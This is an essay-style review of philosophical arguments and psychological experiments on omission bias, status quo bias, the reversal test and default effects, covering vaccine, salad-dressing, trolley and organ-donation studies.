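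Baron and Ritov argue that parents who refuse a vaccine that would lower their child's risk of death undermine their own goals, without necessarily contradicting themselves. People can knowingly treat harmful omissions more leniently than harmful acts, and approve of doing so, yet still lose something they want. Parents therefore cannot easily answer the argument by saying they have thought about it and stand by their choice. But the argument depends on what counts as a goal. A parent may also want not to be the one who kills the child, and refusing the vaccine serves that aim. The obvious reply is that the child then bears the risk to spare the parent's conscience.

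This answer is weaker when the risks fall on different people. Another of Baron and Ritov's examples is seeding hurricanes, which might reduce the total damage but would hurt people whom the storm would otherwise have spared. Seeding would defeat those people's goals too. In the vaccine study, reluctance fell sharply when people learned that the children the vaccine would kill were the same ones who would have died of flu. Baron and Ritov explain this by loss aversion, since people no longer set one sort of death against another. We would also expect this if part of the reluctance was concern for a child who would otherwise have lived.

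### Intuitions that change with the wording

Another argument concerns the evidence for a moral difference between acts and omissions, which is largely intuitions about cases. Kahneman and Tversky asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would certainly save 200, and the other had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose the certain programme. A second group read the same options described as deaths, with 400 people dying under the certain programme, and only 22 percent chose it. Describing outcomes as lives saved suggests a reference point at which everyone dies, while describing them as deaths suggests one at which everyone lives.

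In *Philosophical intuitions and psychological theory* (1998), the philosopher Tamara Horowitz used such findings against Warren Quinn, who had defended a moral difference between doing and allowing harm with a pair of rescue cases. In one, you can save five people if you leave another person to die. In the other, you can reach the five only by driving over a man trapped on the road. Most people accept the first rescue and reject the second. Horowitz thought that prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose, could explain this without any moral principle. On this account, people see the death of the man on the road as a loss because he is safe until you arrive, but see the death of the person left behind as only a forgone gain because that person is already dying.

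However, loss aversion of the usual size seems too weak to explain why people are unwilling to kill one person to save five. If a loss counts double, the net gain is 5 − 2 = 3, so people should be willing to do it. Baron and Ritov noted that loss aversion likewise cannot explain why some people refuse a vaccine that carries any risk at all, unless those people give gains no weight.

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has raised the broader worry that framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable. If someone's verdict changes when only the wording does, at least one of the two verdicts is wrong, though both may feel equally convincing. Mark van Roojen's *Reflective moral equilibrium and psychological theory* (1999) argues in reply to Horowitz that moral thinking also includes reflection on our first reactions. On this view, someone who learns that a reaction depends on the difference between losses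 and forgone gains can still ask whether that difference should matter.

Frances Kamm, another defender of the distinction, answered the psychological challenge in *Moral Intuitions, Cognitive Psychology, and the Harming-Versus-Not-Aiding Distinction* (1998). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* describes a case from her later work. Poisonous snakes will reach a town in a few hours and kill everyone who has not had anti-venom. You are driving five healthy people to the hospital to get it, and you will be too late unless you drive over a healthy person who is blocking the road. All six are well now, so every death would be a loss, yet it still seems wrong to kill the one. The difference between harming and not aiding therefore cannot just be that one causes losses and the other forgoes gains. The case does not show how much loss aversion adds to our reactions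 elsewhere.

Kamm also denies that wording can change whether an act counts as doing or allowing harm. The baseline is what would happen if the agent did not intervene, except where several causes would each have been enough to produce the outcome. The nurse's patient will get 20 milligrams if she stays in her chair, whichever handover note she has read. Colombo objects that Kamm's confidence depends on already accepting one account of the distinction. Colombo still trusts our intuitions in ordinary cases, but less so in unusual or underdescribed ones. Experiments by Fiery Cushman and colleagues found that people's moral approval affects whether they call something doing or allowing. If we call an act "doing harm" partly because we already disapprove of it, the label cannot be our reason for disapproving.

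### Why doing harm might be harder to justify

James Rachels argued that killing is in itself no worse than letting die, using two cases. In the first, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. In the second, Jones enters the bathroom planning to drown his own young cousin, finds the boy unconscious under the water and leaves him there. Jones seems as bad as Smith, even though he only let the boy die.

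Shelly Kagan, though also a critic of the distinction, rejects this inference because it relies on the assumption that a morally relevant feature makes the same difference everywhere. Features may instead interact, in which case we can learn little about other cases from one pair. Quinn replies that the distinction concerns what it takes to justify an act, not how bad an unjustified one is. It is easier to justify the police entering your home without permission than a neighbour doing so, but an unjustified police raid is no better than an unjustified intrusion by a neighbour, and may be worse.

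Quinn bases the distinction between doing and allowing harm on a person's ownership of their body. If others could injure a man whenever they stood to gain more than he stood to lose, he would have no real say over his body, which would be a resource for everyone. Quinn concludes that a right against harm has to be stronger than a right to aid. Frances Howard-Snyder objects that we could give people a say by protecting some other set of rights, such as those over the upper half of the body. Fiona Woollard tries to complete the argument with the idea of imposition. Harming someone intrudes on what is theirs, and so does requiring them to use their body or belongings for others. She argues that to own ourselves we therefore need both protection from harm and permission, within limits, not to help.

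This defence applies much better to the man on the road than to the child who might be vaccinated, because nobody sacrifices the child for someone else's benefit, and the parent owes the child help as well as protection. Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill raise the related problem that almost everything we do will lead to some unforeseeable harm in the distant future, so if doing harm is especially hard to justify, we should apparently do as little as possible. Unruh's answer depends on whether an act raises anyone's risk, judged in advance. By that standard, a vaccine that lowers a child's overall risk of death would also seem acceptable.

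Defenders also disagree about whether taking protection away does harm or merely allows it. Jeff McMahan thinks it merely allows harm if the person who removes the protection also provided it, and the protection either needs that person's continuing effort or has not yet begun to work. On his view, if the nurse and the day doctor count as one team, cancelling the increase at 11:30 allows the patient's pain to continue. Cutting the dose at 12:30 would harm the patient, because the pump is already delivering the extra relief by itself. Quinn and Jonathan Bennett would call both acts doing harm, and Samuel Rickless would call both allowing it.

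### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, set aside these questions about harming and consider only whether a change would have good or bad consequences overall. Their main example is a safe way of raising human intelligence. Some people expect it to do more harm than good, because cleverer people might get bored more easily, compete harder or invent worse weapons. Bostrom and Ord ask these critics whether it would be good to lower intelligence instead. Most would say no, which commits them to thinking that the present level is a local optimum, where a small move in either direction makes things worse. Bostrom and Ord think that anyone who holds this view must explain why, and that a critic who cannot has reason to suspect status quo bias.

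The reasoning is that anything with a wide range of possible values is unlikely to be at its best value by chance. If a pump had thirty settings and one of them was best, a setting chosen at random would be the best one only one time in thirty.

A real example is *Beyond Therapy*, a 2004 report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, which listed problems that much longer lives might bring. The council briefly considered whether lives were already too long, said it would not want to shorten them, and denied that the present lifespan was ideal. It then dropped the subject. Bostrom and Ord reply that anyone who thinks both shorter and longer lives would be worse needs to justify the present length.

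The test shifts the burden of proof, and there are several ways to meet it:

- A process may have selected the current value. Evolution probably gave us a good ratio of heart size to body size. Bostrom and Ord doubt that this works for intelligence, because a larger brain no longer carries the same costs in food and dangerous births.
- Moving may cost more than it gains. The metric system is better, but the United States might still be right not to switch. Making everyone four inches taller would mean changing clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit.
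- The possible losses from a change may be much larger than the possible gains. Uncertainty alone is not enough, since the results could also be better than anyone expects.
- A change might replace people with different people instead of benefiting those who exist. Bostrom and Ord think that this matters only for very large enhancements.

Bostrom and Ord's list does not include promises, but promises need not conflict with the reversal test, which is only about consequences. If the nurse promised the patient that nobody would change his dose overnight, raising or lowering it would break the promise, so she has a reason to keep it at 10 milligrams even if another dose would be better for him. Similarly, people may have made plans expecting a rule to stay the same. Changing it in either direction would disrupt those plans, and Bostrom and Ord could count the disruption as a transition cost.

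A view can pass the reversal test and still be wrong. Michael Sandel opposes genetic enhancement because he thinks parents should be open to children as they come. He also seems to think parents already control their children too much, so he would welcome a move in the other direction. He may be wrong, but he isn't simply attached to the present level of control.

The test also needs something that can go up or down, and it becomes less decisive as the proposed change gets larger. Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, argues that it applies less widely than Bostrom and Ord think and that they missed one way of meeting the burden of proof. Janhonen, in *Wisdom of the Established Pattern*, suggests that there may be some adaptive wisdom in the bias itself. That may be true of some inclinations, but it isn't a general defence.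 Bostrom and Ord give the example of a sweet tooth, which helped our ancestors but now makes people ill. The test is easy to use, even in a prompt asking an AI model to imagine the reversed case.

### The double reversal test

A critic of enhancement could still say that the costs of getting to a higher level of intelligence outweigh the benefits. Bostrom and Ord therefore add a longer thought experiment:

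1. A poison that nobody can remove enters the water supply and will slightly damage everyone's brain. A safe gene therapy would permanently raise intelligence by just enough to make up for it. It seems clear that people should use the therapy.
2. Many years later the poison is about to disappear. The therapy is permanent, so intelligence will rise above its original level unless somebody stops it. It would be absurd to pour new poison into the water to keep things as they are.
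3. But leaving the water alone has the same consequences as using the therapy would have had if there had never been any poison. If the result is good in the one case, there is a strong reason to think it good in the other.

The argument separates the status quo from the default. At the first step, keeping intelligence at its current level takes an act. At the second, the higher level is the default, and anyone who only wanted things to stay the same would have to use the poison. The judgment at the second step already takes account of risks and transition costs, because the population would become more intelligent in either case. Someone could object that people will have got used to the therapy by then, but Bostrom and Ord doubt that this could matter enough to change the conclusion.

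Bostrom and Ord admit that the two situations in their double reversal test may differ in other moral respects, such as the difference between acting and allowing. At the second step people only let intelligence rise, whereas direct enhancement means intervening in healthy people. Someone who thinks such interventions need a special justification can therefore agree that the cleverer world would be better and still oppose creating it. Omission bias may also partly explain why the answer at the second step seems obvious, since leaving the water alone is an omission and poisoning it is a harmful act. The test is better at exposing attachment to the current level of intelligence than a preference for inaction.

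### Valuing what already exists

Bostrom and Ord do not treat a thing's existence as a reason to keep it. The political philosopher G. A. Cohen disagreed. In *Rescuing conservatism* (2011), he defends a bias towards keeping what has value, even when something more valuable could replace it. He argues that we can value a thing as the particular thing it is, or for its special relation to us, and that we should accept some things as given.

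The Book of Job illustrates why something we love can't simply be replaced by something of equal value. After Job's children die, God gives him ten more, but a father who thought the exchange left him no worse off would not have understood what it was to love the first ones. This bias towards keeping what exists is not absolute. Harry's *The Truth in Conservatism* (2007), a blog post on an earlier version of Cohen's paper, quotes him declining to say how far we should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths.

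Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book that contains Cohen's essay, shows that a simple numerical version of the view can justify a mistake once it has been made. Suppose an old building is worth 10, and that existing adds 3 to the value of any building. A replacement worth 12 would not justify demolition, but one worth 14 would. Now suppose the town mistakenly puts up the one worth 12. Because it now exists, it counts for 15, so the town should not replace it with the one worth 14.

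Bad things raise a further problem. By the same reasoning, an existing evil should count as worse than an equally bad new one. Someone with an evil of −10 would count it as −13 and exchange it for one of −12, which would then count as −15 and be worth exchanging for one of −14. Each exchange would seem an improvement while things got steadily worse. Bader concludes that it is better to say that existing things have a status we should respect than to give them extra value.

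In *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value* (2015), Nebel uses Cohen's principle to argue that status quo bias is sometimes rational. Bostrom and Ord define the bias as inappropriate, which would rule this out by definition. Nebel instead defines it as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo, and asks whether there can be a good reason for that preference.

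Many economists judge preferences only by whether they are informed and coherent, and Nebel argues that such standards cannot rule out status quo bias. Better information would not always remove it. Preferring x while x exists and y while y exists is not a contradiction, because the person never holds both preferences at once. It is also not obviously arbitrary to care about what exists now, just as it is not arbitrary to care about what happens to oneself. To condemn the bias, a critic has to make the value claim that the status quo gives us no reason to prefer it.

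It is sometimes plausible that favouring the existing state is a mistake. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to switch British traffic to the right-hand side of the road at no cost, with signs and drivers' memories adjusted overnight. Many people would see no reason to prefer the left just because it is the current side. But a university or a culture may be worth keeping for its own sake. Someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence might say that either change would damage existing ways of life. On Cohen's principle that is a real reason even if the present level of intelligence is not the best one, though Nebel thinks stronger reasons may outweigh it.

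The blog post *Against Conservatism About Value* objects that conservatism about value, which holds that existing valuable things are worth preserving, is just status quo bias turned into a theory. Nebel accepts that people may use the principle as a rationalisation, and warns against doing so when the status quo involves injustice or harm. Even if the principle is sound, it cannot account for much of the experimental evidence. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's participants favoured an existing 70–30 split of a safety budget, and it is hard to believe that they cherished it. A dose of 10 milligrams an hour is not worth preserving for its own sake either.

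### When the charge of bias holds

The charge of bias is strong when:

- the same person bears the risks of acting and of not acting, and acting would lower that person's overall risk;
- a preference changes with the wording although the facts, including who did what, stay the same;
- someone rejects a change in either direction and cannot point to a cost, a risk, a promise or a process that selected the present level.

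It is weak or fails when:

- acting would harm one person to spare others, if Quinn or Woollard is right about what we owe each other;
- any move would cost more than it gained, or would break a promise;
- the change would destroy something valuable for its own sake, and the replacement is not so much better that it outweighs the loss.

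## Experiments on how people judge harmful acts and omissions

Whether favouring inaction is a mistake depends partly on why people do it. They may care about inaction itself, or about something that usually comes with it, such as weaker intentions or an unchanged state of affairs. Psychologists have tried to separate these explanations using vignettes, short written stories in which they change one detail and keep the rest the same.

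### The vaccine and the flu

In Ritov and Baron's 1990 vaccine study, participants considered a flu that killed 10 in 10,000. They named the highest death rate among vaccinated children at which they would still vaccinate their own child. Baron and Ritov report in their 1994 paper that most answers were well below 9 in 10,000. Reluctant participants gave an average of about 5, and some would accept no risk from the vaccine at all.

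In one version of the experiment in their 1994 paper, 41 people gave the probability that they would vaccinate. When the vaccine killed 1 in 10,000, about 20 percent said they probably would not use it. That rose to 34 percent when the vaccine killed 5 and 51 percent when it killed 9. So most people did not lean against vaccinating even when the vaccine was half as deadly as the flu. When the vaccine killed 13, more than the flu, 12 percent said they probably would vaccinate.

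The same participants also considered a vaccine that killed nobody but sometimes failed, so some vaccinated children still died of flu. They were more willing to use this vaccine, although the death rates were the same. Their reluctance therefore depended partly on how the children would die, not only on how many would die.

### The tennis player and the salad dressing

Vaccination is complicated, and many people already have opinions about it. *Omission and commission in judgment and choice* (Spranca, Minsk and Baron, 1991) used simpler stories in which somebody clearly means harm. John, a good club tennis player, is about to face the professional Ivan Lendl in a final worth $20,000 to the winner. The night before, as he gets ready for dinner with Ivan, he remembers that Ivan is allergic to cayenne pepper and that the club's house salad dressing contains it. In one ending, John recommends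 the dressing. In another, Ivan orders it himself and John says nothing, knowing that a warning would change Ivan's mind. Ivan gets a stomach ache in both cases.

The researchers paid 57 students at the University of Pennsylvania to rate how immoral John was in each ending, on a scale from 0 to −100, and to explain their ratings in writing. The students saw all the endings together. Thirty-seven of them (65 percent) rated John's silence less harshly than his recommendation, and only one did the reverse. The results were similar for a second story, in which a witness either lies to the police about a car accident or keeps quiet. Among the students who rated the two differently, the gap ranged from 1 point to 70, with a median of 25. Thirty-four students would also have made John pay more in damages for recommending the dressing than for keeping quiet, while 14 would have awarded the same sum.

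The students may have thought that a man who speaks up wants the harm more than one who keeps quiet. To check this, Spranca and colleagues rewrote the story so that John is about to recommend the dressing when Ivan orders it himself. Of 36 new participants, 33 said that John's intention was the same in both endings, and 10 of those 33 still judged him worse when he spoke. In the witness story the corresponding figure was 5 of 33. Some participants therefore still judged the act worse when they saw the intentions as equal, but their share was much smaller than the 65 percent in the original experiment. Other changes may explain some of the drop, because the new version also left out what happened to Ivan and asked the question differently.

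Another experiment used a medical scenario with no villain. Participants imagined an infection with a 20 percent chance of causing brain damage and a treatment that prevented this but had a 15 percent chance of causing brain damage itself. In other cases the two percentages were swapped. The 48 participants rated both options as a doctor, as a patient and as a public health official. Averaged over all the cases, they rated doing nothing 16 points higher than treating, on a scale from −100 to 100. But this preference seldom outweighed the difference in risk. They preferred doing nothing in 13 percent of the comparisons where it was riskier, and treating in 2 percent of those where treating was riskier.

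Spranca and colleagues point out that most participants in most of their experiments did not distinguish between acts and omissions, so averages like these can wrongly suggest that everyone leans slightly towards inaction. Some participants rejected the distinction outright, and one wrote that "indifference to evil is evil."

### Why an act seems to cause more

Participants who excused John's silence often said that he had not caused the stomach ache. "He just lets it grow", one wrote. Of the 26 participants who showed omission bias and gave clear answers about causation, 22 said that John played a larger causal role when he spoke and that this was a good reason to judge him more harshly. Of 15 who showed no bias, 9 said that his causal role was the same in each ending and that this was why they judged him equally.

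This link does not show which judgment comes first. People may call the recommendation more of a cause because they already condemn it, much as moral approval affected whether people called something doing or allowing in the experiments by Cushman and colleagues. *Asymmetry and symmetry of acts and omissions in punishment* (Handfield, Thrasher and colleagues, 2021) describes evidence that rules also affect judgments of cause. If some plants die after Bob breaks a promise to water them, people judge his failure to be more of a cause than the same failure by somebody who had promised nothing.

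Spranca and colleagues looked for the features that make an omission seem harmless by varying them one at a time. In one story a soldier wants to avoid a dangerous mission, so he makes sure that a radio message does not arrive. There are four endings:

- The antenna is pointing the wrong way and he does not turn it.
- His body is blocking the antenna and he does not move.
- The antenna is pointing the wrong way and works only while he stands beside it, and he steps away.
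- He turns the antenna the wrong way himself.

The soldier does not act in the first two endings and acts in the last two. In the first and third endings, the message would also have been lost if he had never been there. Of 27 participants, 14 thought it worse to keep blocking the antenna than to leave it pointing the wrong way, and the same number thought it worse to turn the antenna than to step away from it. About half the participants therefore considered what would have happened without the soldier, even when comparing two omissions or two acts. In a follow-up with 20 participants, who chose from a list of possible reasons, what would have happened without him was the only feature that made a reliable difference by itself.

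These participants were using something like a philosopher's baseline, comparing the outcome with what would have happened if the agent had been absent. By that standard, the night nurse bears little responsibility if she lets the dose double, since it would have doubled if she had called in sick. Spranca and colleagues reply that this hypothetical absence is irrelevant, because the soldier was there and knew what he was doing.

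Baron and Ritov (2004), in *Omission bias, individual differences, and normality*, later concluded that the bias depends largely on whether somebody causes harm directly or indirectly, rather than on whether they act. For instance, a doctor who switches off a ventilator acts, but the disease kills the patient. If Baron and Ritov are right, people may treat some acts as leniently as omissions, and researchers who compare a direct act with an omission are measuring two differences at once.

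### Separating omission from the status quo

In Samuelson and Zeckhauser's portfolio question, keeping the existing state also meant not acting. Ritov and Baron separated the two in 1992 with stories in which change comes unless somebody prevents it, as with the midnight dose. They also tried other arrangements, and their 1994 paper summarises the results:

| Arrangement | What status quo bias predicts | What omission bias predicts | What people preferred |
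|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping things as they are takes an act, and change takes none | Keep things as they are | Let them change | Letting them change |
| Both options take an act | Keep things as they are | No preference | Neither |
| Both options bring something new, and only one takes an act | No preference | The option that takes no act | The option that takes no act |

Participants also reacted more strongly to a bad outcome from an act than from an omission, whether the act changed the status quo or preserved it. Ritov and Baron concluded that status quo bias, as researchers usually measure it, is at least partly a bias towards omission.

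They also had evidence from a matching task, in which a person names the amount that would make two options equally good instead of choosing between them, so neither option takes an act. No status quo bias appeared, but this support is weaker than it seems because matching may change what people attend to. In the experiments in *Preference reversals in ethicality judgments of medical treatments*, matching led participants to rely on figures for how well a treatment worked, while choosing or rating led them to consider patients' suffering as well. Someone focused on figures might overlook an attachment to the existing state that would have influenced an ordinary choice.

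There is also evidence that people favor the status quo even when keeping it is not an omission. Maurice Schweitzer found omission bias when neither option preserved the status quo, which agrees with the 1992 results. But he also found status quo bias when neither option was an omission, which does not. Samuelson and Zeckhauser's study also suggests a separate status quo bias, because the water commissioner had to name a figure and still stayed near the old one.

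Baron and Ritov went further in 1994 by varying the existing state separately from the results of acting and not acting. In one experiment, 89 people imagined having high cholesterol that would change over the coming year whichever drug they took. For example, it might now be 50 percent above normal and fall to 40 percent above normal on one drug or 30 percent on the other. Some questions had no default, and people had to choose between staying on the current drug and switching. In others the current drug was the default, and the pharmacy would keep supplying it unless they asked their doctor to change it.

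With a default, 44 percent of participants rated doing nothing more favourably than acting for the same result, and 22 percent did the opposite. With no default, 30 percent rated staying more favourably and 25 percent rated switching more favourably, which is not a reliable difference. The gap was widest when the person ended up with the worse of two improvements. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 1 for reaching 40 percent by doing nothing and −14 for reaching it by switching. Letting a drug continue automatically affected the ratings, but only calling it the current drug made little difference.

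In another experiment in the same paper, students judged which of two investors would feel better. Both make the same profit, one by keeping his shares and the other by switching, and each learns that he would have made more by doing the opposite. About 68 percent of 62 students thought that the one who kept his shares would feel better. The result was the same when both options lost money. When each investor had ended up with the better of the two results, 58 percent (for gains) and 55 percent (for losses) thought that the one who switched would feel better. Acting seems to make a result feel worse when the alternative was better, and may make it feel better when the alternative was worse, whether the investor gained or lost money.

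The starting point did matter a little when people rated decisions about pension funds and unemployment policy. They rated an option about 8 points higher if it kept the interest rate exactly as it was, and about 7 points higher if it did the same for the unemployment rate. This difference did not depend on whether the option was an act or an omission.

### Dilemmas that reward action

In sacrificial dilemmas, somebody can kill one person to save several, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley. *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* explains that saving the greater number in the classic versions always takes an act, so researchers can't tell from a refusal to push whether the participant objects to killing or simply prefers not to intervene.

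*Beyond Trolleyology* describes a way to distinguish an objection to sacrificing the man from omission bias. In a changed version of the dilemma, he is already falling in front of the trolley, and his body will save the five unless you grab his arm, so inaction now saves more people. The two versions are mirrored frames, meaning that they have the same possible outcomes but inaction leads to the opposite one in each. Someone who objects to sacrificing the man will refuse to push him in the original version and grab his arm in the changed one, while someone who leaves him alone both times shows omission bias.

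The two versions are not exact mirror images, however. Refusing to push the man follows a rule against killing, while catching him follows a rule about rescue, and many people think the rule against killing is stricter. A person could therefore leave the man alone in both versions on principle. The ward example gives a cleaner comparison, because the nurse gives the same patient the same relief, or withholds it, whether the pump's dose is due to increase or stay the same.

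### The challenge from vaccination and from normality

Connolly and Reb (2003) challenged this research most directly in *Omission Bias in Vaccination Decision*. They asked 103 students and 192 other adults about vaccines whose risks balanced those of the disease, and a clear majority of both groups chose to vaccinate. After further experiments, they concluded that the earlier measures could make most people appear to oppose vaccination when they did not. Jamison and colleagues, who later repeated the tennis experiment, report one of the criticisms, that naming a tolerable death rate is harder than deciding whether to vaccinate.

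Connolly and Reb argued that anticipated regret explains vaccination choices better than a general preference for inaction. Some participants expected to regret vaccinating if it went badly, others expected to regret not vaccinating, and each group chose accordingly. Few mentioned action or inaction when they explained their choices. Omission bias could still have affected them, since people may not notice what influences them. But if the bias were strong and general, most participants should have refused the vaccine when the risks of vaccinating and not vaccinating were equal.

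Baron and Ritov replied in 2004 with new data that showed omission bias, using methods they considered appropriate. They agreed that people differ widely and that some have the opposite tendency, an action bias, but argued that omission bias is still a concern even if only a substantial minority have it. This is a reasonable answer for a vaccination programme, where a minority of refusals can do a lot of damage, but it concedes a good deal to the critics about how people in general reason.

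Another rival explanation is that people dislike what is unusual and that acting is usually less common than not acting. Prentice and Koehler (2003) tested this in *A Normality Bias in Legal Decision Making* with hundreds of mock jurors, using one case about medical malpractice and another about a stockbroker's losses. Some defendants did something unusual by acting and others by leaving things alone. Jurors blamed and punished defendants more when a bad result followed an unconventional treatment or share portfolio, and whether the defendant had acted made essentially no difference.

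Baron and Ritov also found a normality bias, but it was small and could not explain the omission bias they observed. The setting may account for part of the disagreement. Courts expect a careful professional to do roughly what other careful professionals do, so a juror could sensibly take an unconventional treatment as evidence of carelessness, whereas a parent deciding about a vaccine has no such standard to depart from.

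Inaction can look worse than action when people expect action. In the 1991 treatment experiment, a few participants favoured treating because they thought it better to do something than to wait passively for an epidemic. *Types of decorations, their social meaning and influence on moral injury* reports a more recent vignette experiment on military decorations. It measured moral injury, which is lasting distress over having done, or failed to prevent, something that violates one's moral beliefs. Participants reported more moral injury in a scenario where harm followed from inaction, which is a failure of duty for a soldier, than in one where it followed from action.

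### A replication and a pooled estimate

Another criticism was that participants in the early experiments saw the act and the omission side by side, which may have prompted them to look for a difference. Jamison, Yay and Feldman (2020), in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios*, therefore showed each of 313 American adults only one ending of the tennis story and one of the witness story. They registered their plans in advance and required participants to answer comprehension questions before continuing.

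Participants still judged the act more immoral than the omission, by 0.45 standard deviations in the tennis story and 0.47 in the witness story. If ratings follow a bell curve, there is about a 62 percent chance that a random person who read about John's recommendation would judge him more harshly than a random person who read about his silence, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. Participants also awarded the victim more compensation after an act than after an omission.

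A drawback of the new design is that people who read only one ending also thought the omitter had intended the harm less than the actor did, by 0.28 standard deviations for John and 0.58 for the witness. Since intention is a good reason to judge somebody harshly, some of the difference in blame may not be a bias. In the older design, readers saw both endings and could tell that the intention was the same. Jamison and colleagues also report that participants saw the act as more of a cause, but they asked whether John understood that his behaviour would affect Ivan as it did, which is closer to a measure of foresight than of causation.

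Participants thought that John would regret his silence more than his recommendation, the opposite of the usual pattern for investors. Jamison and colleagues suggest that participants may have imagined him wishing he had done more to win, or that people are reluctant to believe that somebody they condemn feels remorse.

Yeung, Yay and Feldman (2022), in *Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions*, pooled the 49 available effects, which came from 21 samples in 13 articles. The average effect was 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.77, so the true average could be slight or fairly large. Some tests suggested that journals had favored positive results over null ones, but the effect remained after most corrections for this.

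The effect also varies a lot between studies. In a preliminary analysis in *Omission-Commission Asymmetries in Morality*, Yeung, Yay and Feldman put the average effect at 0.80 and attributed about 94 percent of the variation between studies to real differences rather than chance. Effects were larger when participants compared an act and an omission directly. They left out dilemmas in which helping some people means harming others, so the average does not apply to the footbridge case and mostly concerns cases where the same person or group bears the harm either way.

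The pooled effect was larger for judgments of morality and blame than for decisions. This fits the argument by DeScioli, Christner and Kurzban in *The Omission Strategy* (2011) that judgments and decisions should not be treated as one phenomenon. A parent who expects to suffer more if the vaccine kills the child than if the flu does may choose inaction to avoid that regret. Someone reading about John has no such regret to avoid, so there must be another reason the reader judges his recommendation more harshly. A person might therefore condemn harmful acts more than harmful omissions without avoiding such acts in their own decisions.

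### Stories and real stakes

Vignettes let researchers isolate one feature of a choice. By changing a sentence, a researcher can describe the same patient facing the same risk with and without an automatic prescription, which no field study could arrange. The same sentences can also be put to an AI model. Participants do not seem to give whatever answer the researchers appear to want. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* includes a test in which 752 people read a dilemma about a vet experimenting on animals. Some received hints towards one answer or the other, and the hints made no detectable difference.

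Participants do not always accept the facts they are given. In the 1994 vaccine experiments, Baron and Ritov told participants exactly how many unvaccinated children would die in the coming year, but people were still more willing to vaccinate when more children had died the year before. Asked why, several said that last year's deaths must be some guide to next year's. They were correcting the experimenters' forecast, which looks like status quo bias in the data but is closer to ordinary caution.

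People who judge a written scenario don't pay for a wrong answer or have to live with it. Handfield and colleagues had students play a repeated game for real money, with 580 participants across all their experiments. In each round of the main version, a player could press a red button to earn 40 units, which cost a victim 120. Other players could restore the victim's money by pressing a green button, at a shared cost of 40 units. If the harm went ahead, a bystander could propose fines for those who had pressed red and those who had refused to press green. The victim could accept or reject the proposal, and fining cost both the bystander and the victim money.

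In roughly half of the cases, bystanders proposed no fine. In 11 to 15 percent they proposed fining only those who had acted, in 5 percent only those who had refused to help, and in about 35 percent both. In a later version, with two players of each kind, the average proposed fine was 4.17 units for an act and 1.17 for an omission. People also preferred to fine acts even when fining omissions would have prevented harm more cheaply, though cost had a modest effect. Handfield and colleagues suggest that this preference makes sense outside the laboratory. For example, one person drops litter on a beach, but everybody who passes fails to pick it up, so it is easier to punish the litterer.

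The game partly supports the vignette findings, because people will spend money to punish acts more harshly than omissions. It also confirms that many people do not distinguish between the two. Of the players who ever proposed a fine in the main experiment, 78 percent fined an omission at least once. Asked afterwards, 51 percent thought it fairer to punish the act, 30 percent thought both equally fair and 19 percent thought it fairer to punish the omission. The harsher fines for acts came mainly from players who thought acts deserved them.

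The players' choices when their own money was at stake fit the theory less well. On average, they pressed the red button at 68 percent of their opportunities and refused to press green at 61 percent. If they had strongly preferred to harm by omission, they should have pressed red less often than they refused to help. The comparison is rough, because a player who refused could hope that somebody else would pay. Still, the results show no sign that players avoided the harmful act. The sums were also small, and nobody's health depended on them.

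Evidence that omission bias affects real vaccination decisions is indirect. Baron and Ritov cite a study in which mothers who showed omission bias on test questions were more resistant to a real vaccine that can in rare cases cause death or lasting damage. Sherman, Vallen and colleagues (2021) found that parents with a stronger omission bias gave vaccination a lower priority and trusted medical providers less. These correlations do not show that the bias caused the reluctance. A parent who already distrusts vaccines will find it easy to say on a questionnaire that harm from a vaccine is worse than harm from a disease.

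## Experiments on why a default changes what people choose and feel they owe

In the vignettes about vaccines and salad dressing, one option happened to need no action. But somebody sets the default in a pension scheme or a donor register, and the people it applies to can usually tell.

Researchers have proposed three explanations of why people keep defaults. Keeping a default saves effort, people may read it as a recommendation from whoever set it, and it may become their reference point, so that giving it up feels like a loss. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019) call these ease, endorsement and endowment in *When and why defaults influence decisions*. All three can operate at once.

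It matters morally which explanation is right. Suppose the night nurse lets the pump go up to 20 milligrams. If she does this because she is tired, the default gives her no reason to think 20 is the right dose. If she takes the programmed dose to be the doctor's considered judgment, she has a reason, probably a good one. If she already thinks of the higher dose as the patient's, cancelling it will seem to her like taking something from him. Governments face a similar question when they defend a default by saying it steers people towards what they themselves want. Beraldo and Karpus (2021), in *Nudging to donate organs*, argue that this defence can work for only two of the three explanations, and that it is often unclear whether it does.

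### Telling the explanations apart

Experimenters can test whether effort explains default effects by making it about as easy to reject the default as to keep it. The effects still appear when switching takes a single click, so effort cannot be the whole explanation. *The Limits of Defaults* (White et al., 2021) found that a default's advantage shrinks or vanishes when people take longer to decide. That suggests people are using a shortcut, but not necessarily out of laziness, since a person in a hurry may also follow the default because it looks like a recommendation.

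The finding is in some tension with research on nudges, which are changes to how options are presented that steer people without removing any option. According to *Emotion Beyond Bias*, a 2026 review, people are more susceptible to a nudge when they already want the option it favors, but no more susceptible when they decide automatically than when they deliberate.

Researchers can test whether people see a default as a recommendation by asking them what they think the person who set it believes, or by varying who set it. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite an experiment in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them.

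The effect of the reference point is harder to isolate. In another experiment they cite, Moshinsky and Bar-Hillel arbitrarily labelled a policy option "the status quo", and people found it more attractive. The label saved no one effort, but people might still have guessed, as with the 70–30 safety budget, that there were good grounds for the policy, and so taken the label as a kind of recommendation.

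### A default as a recommendation

*Recommendations Implicit in Policy Defaults* (McKenzie, Liersch and Finkelstein, 2006) reports four experiments on organ donation and retirement saving. Some participants played the policymaker and chose the default. Those who were willing to donate their organs, and who thought other people ought to, were more likely to make everyone a donor unless they objected. Other participants learned which default a policymaker had chosen, and guessed that one who chose the donor default was more likely to be a donor and to think people ought to donate.

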